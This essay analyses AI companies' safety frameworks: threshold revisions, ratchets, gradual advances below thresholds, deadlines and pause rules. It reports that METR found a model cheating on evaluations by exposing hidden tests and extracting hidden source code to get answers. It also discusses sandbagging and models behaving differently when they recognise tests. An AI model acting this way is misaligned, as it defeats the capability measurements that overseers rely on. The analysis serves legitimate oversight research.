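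Anthropic kept moving the remaining threshold. In April, it specified that the threshold meant a doubled pace of AI progress, not doubled researcher productivity, which is easier to achieve. In July, it excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays level. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a level trend might simply continue.

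The changes to the threshold mattered less than the change to what the policy required once it was met. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the July revision, so neither change had put it out of reach. But by then the policy called for projects and reports, while the older versions had implied a pause if safeguards were not ready.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was a "living document", and its first big revision came sixteen months later. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the cut from four levels to two as a simplification. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi accepts that one could call the lower levels useless, since every new model was at least Medium and OpenAI could release Medium models anyway. He still values them because they showed how close a model was to real danger, which is much of the purpose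 of a warning level.

OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Zvi found this unconvincing, pointing out that the old Critical level described content that could move "almost anyone" to act. Google's September 2025 framework does include harmful manipulation, according to METR's comparison. OpenAI also created research categories for dangers it did not yet understand well enough to set thresholds. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, these include autonomous replication and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

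The same revision tightened OpenAI's rules on misaligned models inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this much better than the single sentence on alignment in the old text, but criticizes OpenAI for not saying how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety rules just as GPT-6 Astra approached the Critical level for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI rated Astra Critical two weeks later without first raising the threshold, although the timing of the announcement had invited suspicion.

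Google's changes are harder to classify. In September 2025 Google DeepMind sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats needing the strictest governance, and said it would keep applying protections before models reached those levels. A narrower definition may leave some worrying models below the critical level. The tracked levels added in April 2026 cover some of the range below it, and the one for stealth became relevant with Gemini 4 Argon less than six months later.

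### The companies' reasons and the critics' replies

When it announced the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that its early thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.

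In the announcement, Anthropic also cited slow government action and later safeguards that a single company might be unable to implement alone. The research organisation RAND has described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

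The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds the argument that a company stopping alone could help less careful rivals. This argument has a weak point, because Anthropic conceded there that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and the old policy already had an exception for it. Anthropic could have kept its promise to stop and used the exception if needed. Williams and Freund considered and rejected that option, because a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that it was adding very little risk. They also say the prospect of a costly pause gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

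They still think the change had drawbacks. Breaking the pause promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and keeping it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A risk report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Nine months later, Amodei called for giving government the power to block training.

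Other critics care more about trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind it. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that many now expect it to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with business.

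### How a ratchet would work

Anthropic's policy already has two weak ratchets. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises "equally or more robust measures over time". For its safety roadmap, it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them, and it keeps a public archive of goals that it has completed or substantially changed. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company need not publish the new text until the day it takes effect. Because Anthropic can amend the whole policy, it can also delete these promises, so a working ratchet has to cover the amendment rule.

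Under such a ratchet, a developer could tighten a rule immediately on its own, but loosening one would require consent from a party that gains nothing from the change, such as a government agency. Anthropic's trust is a possible starting point. Since April 2026, the company has needed the trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers, but the board only has to consult the trust on changes to the policy.

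A change to a threshold is at least partly a loosening if any model that met the old threshold would fall short of the new one. The May 2026 change to the biology threshold loosened it in one respect and tightened it in another. A model that greatly helps an expert team build something far worse than COVID-19, but cannot replace a leading specialist, meets only the old wording. A model that can replace the specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 meets only the new wording. The ratchet would apply the new wording immediately and keep the old wording in force until someone outside the company agreed to drop it.

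Notice of a looser threshold should last at least as long as models usually take to go from the warning level to the halt level. If the halt level is four times the warning level and capability doubles every 89 days, that is 178 days. At that pace, a company that proposed a looser halt level on the day its model reached the warning level would still be bound by the old halt level when the model reached it. Even 90 days' notice in February 2026 would have kept the entry-level researcher threshold in force until 25 May, and Anthropic would have had to keep saying whether its new models had reached it.

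A change should also not apply to a model already in testing. Anthropic had been holding back Claude Mythos since February, so this rule would probably have kept that model under the old policy even after the notice period ended. The rule would have to be tied to the pretrained base model rather than the product name, or a company could train the same base model a little more and call the result a new model, subject to the new rules.

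Some thresholds also move without being amended, because they compare a model with whatever else is available. As rivals improve, the same model looks less dangerous. A fixed baseline prevents this. For biology, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

### When loosening is right

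A strict ratchet would also lock in mistakes. In 2023 Anthropic set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, mainly to have some limit while it learned more about the threat. By October 2024 it had concluded that models at that level did not need ASL-3 safeguards, which it was preparing against chemical and biological weapons. It first put those safeguards in place in May 2025. If a model had reached the old threshold in October 2024 under a strict ratchet, Anthropic might have had to stop for about seven months to wait for safeguards it no longer thought that capability required. Staff and investors would have had good reason to doubt the next halt. Developers who knew every threshold was permanent would also set fewer of them, or make them vaguer.

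Anthropic handled this correction fairly well. It kept the old threshold as a checkpoint that required more testing, and it added the AI research threshold for a danger it considered more serious. A ratchet could require the same of any correction. The developer would publish its evidence that the threshold was wrong, have an outside reviewer check it, and set another trigger for the same danger. The February 2026 change would have failed this requirement because Anthropic did not replace the lower research level.

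The longer test interval is harder to judge. Anthropic said that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. Under the lead-time formula, testing every six months instead takes 91 days off the usable lead time. If more careful tests understate capability by less, they add back d × log₂(F) days, where d is the doubling time in days and F is how many times larger the understatement was in the rushed tests. The change therefore adds lead time overall only if F is greater than 2^(91/d).

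At a doubling time of 207 days, F is about 1.4, so the longer interval is justified if rushed testing made models look at least 1.4 times weaker than careful testing would have. At 89 days, F is about 2.0, a much harder standard to meet. A change that was sensible on the slower trend could therefore become a mistake on the faster one, even if the rule stayed the same. An expiry date would deal with this by restoring the old interval after, say, a year unless the company could show that the longer one was still justified.

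## Can developers keep advancing just below each rung?

A fixed threshold can still fail if developers approach it in small steps. A safety framework has to specify when a model needs a full assessment, as well as what result would count as reaching a rung. If each model is compared only with its predecessor, small gains can add up to a large one without triggering a full assessment.

In a hypothetical example, a rule requires a full assessment whenever a model is at least twice as capable as the developer's last release, and a developer releases four models, each 1.9 times as capable as the one before. No release triggers an assessment, yet the third model is 1.9 × 1.9 × 1.9 ≈ 6.9 times as capable as the starting model. The table applies the same twofold rule with three different baselines.

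| Release | Capability, compared with the start | Baseline: last release | Baseline: last full assessment | Baseline: fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9× | No assessment | No assessment | No assessment |
| 2 | 3.6× | No assessment | Assess | Assess |
| 3 | 6.9× | No assessment | No assessment | Assess |
| 4 | 13× | No assessment | Assess | Assess |

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required a new full assessment once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the last one, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Below both thresholds, Anthropic considered no further testing necessary. If each new model had 1.9 times the effective compute of the one before, the third model after an assessment would have needed a new one. The six-month limit was the better protection, because it applied however small the steps were.

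The current version does not specify a multiple. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of a newly released model if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, can count as such an analysis, so the baseline can rise with each release. Risk reports, due every three to six months, cover all public models, which limits how much small advances can add up without being examined. Models that only staff use are covered less, because a report includes them only if Anthropic decides that their risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report.

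### When the threshold itself is relative

A late assessment will still show that a model has passed an absolute threshold, but it may never show this if the threshold depends on what other models can do. This is how the risk creep described by the Frontier Model Forum arises. Microsoft, for example, considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon looks for "material" help beyond existing tools, and Meta looks for outcomes that nobody could achieve before.

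Suppose, again with invented figures, that five developers release models in turn, and each model makes a certain kind of attack 15% more likely to succeed than the best tool already available. The likelihood doubles over the five releases (1.15⁵ = 2.01), although no developer added more than 15%. One careless developer can also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers* that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies, while discussion of risk management often focuses on one company at a time. They want more standardised practices, partly so that governments can see how much each system contributes to the total. Without that information, every developer in the example could truthfully report a small increase in risk.

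### Frequent releases or deliberate avoidance

A company that releases a model every two or three months could easily stay under a twofold rule without meaning to. If capability doubles every d days and releases come g days apart, each model is 2^(g/d) times as capable as the last, which is less than two whenever g is smaller than d. METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 69 days later. On METR's 89-day doubling trend, capability would grow 1.7 times in that gap. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, at most 88 days after its predecessor, so on-trend progress would again have fallen short of doubling. Real progress is less even than this trend, and Astra's cyber skills advanced enough for OpenAI to rate it Critical.

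METR measured one such small step in November 2025. It put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and judged the newer model a low-risk incremental improvement. Seven months and several releases later, METR's usual method gave 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR revised its task suite in between, so the fourfold rise is approximate.

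Deliberate avoidance would involve steps such as choosing easier tests, making little effort to bring out a model's abilities, or training it to score badly on the measure that counts. There is little public evidence of this. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues thought companies might understate risks to stay below a threshold, but that is an opinion about incentives. In a reply to Davidmanheim, the commenter Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could surely worsen its perplexity score while barely reducing the abilities it cares about, but he does not claim that any developer has done so.

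Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic announced that it had met its automated-research threshold based on a forecast, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it was sure the model was Critical. But Anthropic's threshold mostly required projects and reports, and OpenAI was already responding to the Hugging Face breach, so neither case shows what a developer would do in ordinary circumstances at a rung with expensive requirements.

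Reports that a model is close to a threshold but hasn't reached it are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic reported this about Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and Google made a more hedged report about Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn. Both steady, honest progress and avoidance produce such reports, but one difference is how long the reports continue. On the 89-day trend, a developer whose best model is halfway to a threshold should reach it in about three months, and one at three-quarters in about five weeks. If a developer still calls its models close a year later, then progress has slowed, the original estimate was wrong, or someone is holding the models back or moving the threshold. Developers could make this easier to judge by publishing how far away they think a threshold is and when they expect to reach it.

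### French firms with 49 employees

Economists have measured this sort of avoidance where laws apply above a numerical threshold. Many French labour rules, including the duty to set up a works council, have applied to firms with 50 or more employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen compared the sizes of French firms between 1995 and 2007 with the sizes an economic model predicted without the rules. The actual distribution has a bulge just below 50 employees and a gap just above. From the size of this distortion, they estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour.

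If a cost of that size makes firms stay small, the cost of idling a large training run would give an AI developer a much stronger motive to stay just below a rung. The French method would not detect this, because it looks for a bulge in the distribution of many thousands of firms, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A firm also knows its headcount and can stay at 49 for decades, whereas a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, and would lose ground to rivals by standing still.

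The French result bears on ladder design because firms there face many obligations at the same size, so crossing that threshold sharply raises their costs. Spreading remedies over several rungs makes each crossing less burdensome and should weaken the motive to stop just short of it. Most of the burden remains at the halt rung, so developers are most likely to avoid crossing that one.

### One model, three measurements

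A developer does not need to hold a model below a rung if testers cannot tell whether the model has reached it. METR (2026) ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

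The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. The right-hand column shows where each result falls on an illustrative ladder with a warning level at 45 hours and a halt level at 167 hours, or a month of skilled work.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below the warning level |
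| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Between the two levels |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Past the halt level |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the highest figure at nearly seven weeks of full-time work. That is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about four and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress on the 89-day trend. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The same choice mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR disqualified 14 of its 385 runs, and counting them as successes would have raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

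None of the ways to score a run in which a model steals the answer is clearly right. Such a run shows some skill at finding flaws, but not that the model could have done the task. Counting it as a failure may be unfair, because the model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which adds an error that METR's intervals do not cover.

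METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. Because its own measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is probably right, since OpenAI did not release a model rated even High in that category until November. But it rested partly on evidence from the developer, whose communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

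### What each fix would cost

**Cumulative baselines** address small steps directly, but if the baseline is fixed, every new model soon needs a full assessment. In the invented example, this happens from the second model onwards, even for models hardly better than one just tested. Resetting the baseline only after a full assessment avoids most of that repetition. For thresholds based on risk, the Frontier Model Forum also objects that threats change, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI, while a fixed baseline does not. A model could then cross a threshold by giving help that has since become available everywhere.

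A rule can also avoid measuring small steps. METR had defined incremental development as a capability gain no greater than the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. It then recognised that this was circular, because a forecast that incremental progress is safe is uninformative if any large gain stops counting as incremental. It decided to define future forecasts by inputs such as calendar time or growth in compute, which testers can know before they see the results. Testing every three months, whatever has changed, would work the same way, and a false alarm would only mean an unnecessary test.

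**Safety margins** trigger a response before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped it in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. On a time-horizon ladder, a sixfold margin would lower a 167-hour halt level to 28 hours. If 167 hours were the true danger point, a halt triggered between those levels would come up to 230 days early, assuming time horizons double every 89 days. Even with a margin, developers and testers could have disagreed about whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 or 71 hours.

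In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based the margin on a projection instead. It estimated how fast OpenAI's time horizons had been growing, assumed that the company might have had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier, and took a value near the top of the resulting range. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. A 10-hour rung based on the projection would have been triggered in November 2025. METR's usual method put GPT-5.6 Sol above 10 hours seven months later, so whether triggering the rung in November would have been a false alarm or a useful warning depends on how much notice it was meant to give.

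**Triggers on the rate of change** don't depend on how a developer divides its progress into releases. Anthropic's automated-research threshold works this way. It compares current progress partly with the fastest pace the company sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to research, so recent, faster years don't raise the baseline. But a developer can still stay just below the threshold rate. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth in effective compute, so a developer working at 1.9 times the pace would see about 65-fold growth every year and never meet the condition. Ordinary bursts of progress, such as those from a large purchase of chips, would cause false alarms. Anthropic's second condition, that AI plausibly explain much of the gain, filters out some of these but gives whoever decides another reason to conclude that the threshold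 hasn't been met.

Unannounced tests address deliberate avoidance better than frequent releases do. Caputo and colleagues propose classifying systems at defined points, from before pretraining until after deployment. A developer can prepare for those points, so evaluators could also test at times they choose, with tasks the developer has not seen. But a surprise test could raise an alarm over an experimental version that the developer was about to discard, or give false reassurance about a faulty one. During the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR received two versions within four days, learned on 11 November that the later one was final, and heard the next day that a bug might have affected it.

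Combining several indicators makes any single one less worth gaming, but the rule for combining them affects both detection and false alarms. Suppose a developer tracks five independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 60% chance of detecting a real crossing (invented figures). If any one of them is enough to trigger a response, the system detects 99% of crossings but raises a false alarm 23% of the time. Requiring two of the five cuts false alarms to about 2% and still detects 91% of crossings. Real indicators would do worse because they tend to fail together. For example, a model that cheats on one set of software tasks will probably cheat on another.

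All these fixes apply to models that a developer has already trained or is training. Stein-Perlman objects more broadly to limits on what models can do, because developers keep improving their algorithms while they wait below the limit. If efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer that spends two years below a rung without adding chips can then train with nine times the effective compute, and its next model could pass several rungs at once.

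## Do deadlines and default-to-pause rules prevent endless deferral?

A developer that admits it has reached a halt level may still never stop, because the people in charge can put off the halt without refusing it. They can order another test because the last one was unclear, add an interim safeguard and wait to see how well it works, or send the question for further review. Each of these is often sensible, and anyone who proposes one can honestly say the rule still stands.

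Suppose a developer has reached a halt level without adequate safeguards, and a committee meets every 90 days to decide whether work must stop. Each time, it has an 80% chance of granting another 90 days. The chance that work is still going on after four meetings, almost a year later, is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. After eight meetings it is still 17%. On average the committee takes 450 days to stop the work. If time horizons doubled every 89 days throughout, the developer's models could do tasks about 33 times as long after 450 days.

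Real committees may do worse, since an extension that caused no visible harm makes the next one easier to grant. If the chance of an extension rose from 80% to 85%, 90% and 95% over the four meetings, the chance of four extensions in a row would be 58%, compared with 41% if it stayed at 80%.

A deadline can also lapse without any meeting. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the safety level above ASL-3, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without defining ASL-4 in the promised detail. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later told the outlet that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered tests for warning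 signs, which were missing. The company never had to announce a missed deadline, because it had changed the rule seven months before reaching ASL-3.

Most deadlines in current proposals apply to reporting. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, according to The Decoder, would have developers publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. A company could meet both deadlines for years while working at a level whose conditions it had not met.

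### Four parts of a deadline that holds

A **dwell limit** caps how long a developer may work at a rung without meeting its conditions. Its effect depends on what starts and resets the clock. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart, and at that pace a 270-day limit that restarted with each model would never run out. The clock should therefore start when the first model reaches the rung and keep running when later models are released.

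**A maximum number of extensions** is necessary because a committee could otherwise renew a dwell limit forever, and the limit would only require it to keep meeting. If the committee in the example can grant at most two extensions, it cannot grant more time at its third meeting. The table shows the chance that a developer that never satisfies the conditions is still working after each meeting.

| Day of the meeting | No limit on extensions | At most two extensions |
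|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80% | 80% |
| 180 | 64% | 64% |
| 270 | 51% | 0% |
| 360 | 41% | 0% |
| 720 | 17% | 0% |

The average time before work stops falls from 450 days to about 220. The committee behaves exactly as before at its first two meetings, so the entire reduction comes from developers that would otherwise have received a third extension.

Under a default-to-pause rule, work stops if the deadline arrives and nobody has made a decision. Suppose that by the deadline reviewers have approved 50% of projects, refused 10% and not finished with the other 40%. Work continues on 90% of projects if the default is to continue, but on only 50% if the default is to pause. The default also affects when developers send their data. A developer that can keep working during a review gains by sending its data late, while one that has to wait will send it as early as it can.

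Most proposals for American law would instead let development continue unless the government acts. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Amodei's November plan would give an agency much wider power, but as he outlines it, the agency would still have to act before anything stopped.

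A default-to-pause rule also needs a mechanism that stops development without anyone having to act, because otherwise development continues by default. In September, an OpenAI training run that was supposed to stop automatically kept going until staff stopped it by hand.

Conditions for restarting should be in writing before the stop. Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is evidence of real work, but outsiders can't tell from it how many issues remain or how many would be too many. A more useful condition would be a result that somebody else can check, such as an outside team trying for 30 days to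 copy the model's weights and failing.

Restart conditions should also cover how fast development can proceed after a pause. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that pausing and restarting before the critical period may leave developers with no more time during that period, or even less. This is probably because some progress continues during a pause. The AI Futures Project notes that even if the government made companies spend all their computing power on serving customers, the companies might stockpile training data for later, and human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A rule could therefore limit a developer's first training run after a pause to the scale planned before the pause.

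The reviewers need a deadline too, or a halt could last forever because nobody gets round to lifting it. They might have 30 days to answer a request to restart and publish their reasons, with work stopped until they do.

### The waiting period as a worked case

Amodei's speed limit is the most developed deadline currently proposed. It would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and the developer could keep training other models with older tools.

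This is a small-scale default-to-pause rule, since the new model is off limits to capability research without anyone having to show that it is dangerous. But unlike a dwell limit, which stops work when it expires, a waiting period lets work start when it expires unless the agency has stepped in, even if no one has learned anything about the model. A study as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one, though this is only a rough guide because METR examined a trend and not a single model. Requiring a finished evaluation before the wait can end would close this gap, but someone would again have to judge whether the evaluation was good enough.

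Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that Amodei may lengthen it over time. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt, but Mynavi News (2026) reports that staff may use a model for this work only after the company has confirmed internally that it is safe to use.

The exemption is hard to police because the same work can serve both purposes. Suppose staff use a new model to find flaws in training tasks that let models earn rewards by cheating. Fixing those flaws should make the next model more honest and will probably make it more capable too. Tech Trenches objects that the company draws this line for itself. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge it, but the blogger points out that he does not commit anyone to checking the 14 days, recording which jobs used the model or publishing the record. The blogger also objects to the trial by quoting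 Amodei's own argument for legislation, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

The AI Futures Project proposed a longer version in August. Its best guess was that, for AI research, companies should use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. It would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. It also suggested confining safety research to a share of computing power and requiring companies to publish the results of work done with that share. If a company used it to make its models more capable, its rivals could read the research.

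On the 89-day trend, the newest model has a time horizon about 1.1 times that of a model 14 days older, 1.6 to 2.0 times that of one 60 to 90 days older, and about 8.4 times that of one nine months older. The longest version of the rule would therefore do far more than the others to keep companies doing AI research with clearly weaker models. The AI Futures Project values this because it delays the point at which models could sabotage the research or align their successors with themselves. The public would also usually get a model before the company's researchers could use it to develop the next one, the reverse of present practice. The rule has more effect the more AI speeds up its own development, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to object.

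Political bargaining tends to shorten review periods. A presidential executive order of June 2026 set up a government programme to review the most capable models before their release to trusted partners. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the review may last up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier plan, and companies take part voluntarily.

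### How much time the delays would buy

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project have estimated what the different delays would achieve. They look at two milestones: an AI that matches the best human researchers at AI research and so automates it fully, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
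|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, they estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though they think this figure is slightly too low.

These estimates are all medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. As of 30 November, according to Tech Trenches, the proposal had no bill text, sponsor or committee in Congress, so a January start was already out of reach. The second assumption matters more because Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A developer that advanced in small steps might never have to wait, and the rule would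 then gain much less than two months. The two-week estimate assumes that the 14-day rule stays in force throughout the rapid acceleration, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment.

The six-week pretraining delay achieves less than the two-week waiting period because it happens only once and research goes on in the meantime. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic's smaller internal research projects have continued, so the run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers discover before then. The waiting period applies to every new model, and each time it leaves researchers with weaker tools. The later milestone probably moves further because more models go through the wait before anyone reaches it.

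Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because a six-week delay can lose a company customers and still hardly change when someone builds a dangerous model. The security work alone may also have made the delay worthwhile.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's call for pacing to slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate, and he wants the car to stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from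 real danger. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days. Lifland's figures are even lower, presumably because researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait.

The underlying forecasts are also unsettled. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than it had with its previous model. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group shortened its timelines. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the group about 2027, putting the chance of fully automated AI research that year somewhat under 50%. The delay estimates may be more reliable than the dates, because they compare the same model with and without a rule, and an error in the starting point affects both sides. An error in how much AI contributes to research would not cancel out, because a waiting period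 reduces that contribution.

### Objections

Reviewers may rush approvals as a deadline approaches, and there is good evidence of this from medicine. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions piled up just before its drug review deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems once they were on the market. A default-to-pause rule removes one reason to rush, because running out of time does not let anything dangerous through. It would probably not remove the pressure, since the agency did not have to approve drugs by its deadlines either. Requiring developers to submit all their evidence a month before the deadline, and holding anything later over to the next review, would help.

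Deadlines also put pressure on whoever decides whether safeguards are sufficient, because developers then need that approval to continue. In the example with two extensions, 64% of developers are still working at the third meeting. If half of them persuade the committee that inadequate safeguards are good enough, 32% continue, not far below the 41% still working after four meetings with no limit. The 32% are arguably worse for safety, because they now have an approval and no further deadline. If a separate, tougher judge approved only one in ten, about 6% would continue. Limits on extensions therefore do little without an independent judge.

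The pressure to approve a model also depends on how much its developer loses by stopping. 80,000 Hours points out that companies could stop building stronger models and customers could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If a developer must stop training and research with the new model when the dwell limit ends, but can keep selling existing ones, it has less reason to fight for an approval it does not deserve. The waiting period reduces the pressure further, since an inspector only has to check a model's age and what people are using it for.

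A deadline that binds only one company helps its rivals. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". A law would remove this advantage within the United States by binding every frontier developer at once.

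Competition with China is a harder problem. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying their models and algorithms. On that estimate, American companies could be delayed two months by a rule, or halt for several months, and still keep their lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which no domestic deadline can provide.

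The most awkward difficulty is that a deadline starts to run only when someone admits that a developer has reached a rung. METR thought that models dated 15 July might already have crossed Anthropic's automated-research threshold, but Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold 118 days after that date. A 90-day dwell limit that began on 15 July would have expired four weeks before the announcement. The AI Futures Project likewise warns that if governments wait to act until AI can replace human software engineers, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that it has reached this one. Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei, who promises to stop if Anthropic cannot build AI safely, expects to notice in time.

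Backdating is a partial answer. If evaluators later conclude that a model reached the rung in July, the months since July count against the limit, so a developer gains nothing by admitting it late. Another partial answer is to start the clock when tests can no longer rule out that the model has reached the rung, the standard OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Astra in August. Embedded evaluators could also have the right to start the clock themselves.

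The waiting period avoids most of the problem because it begins on a definite date, when a training run ends. The rule would still have to cover unfinished versions of a model, which staff may be able to use before training is complete. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. It adds that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Outsiders also cannot see when a model finished training, so a regulator would need access to the developer's logs to know when the wait had begun.

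## Has the last rung been used in banking and public finance?

The deadlines proposed for AI have almost no track record, but two older systems of graduated triggers have been in use for decades. A 1991 US rule requires regulators to close a bank within about 90 days once its capital falls into the lowest category, unless they record a reason not to. Between 2006 and early 2010, 117 banks fell into that category, and regulators closed all of them. The European Union's procedure for governments with large deficits ends in a fine, which no government has had to pay.

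### The American bank rule

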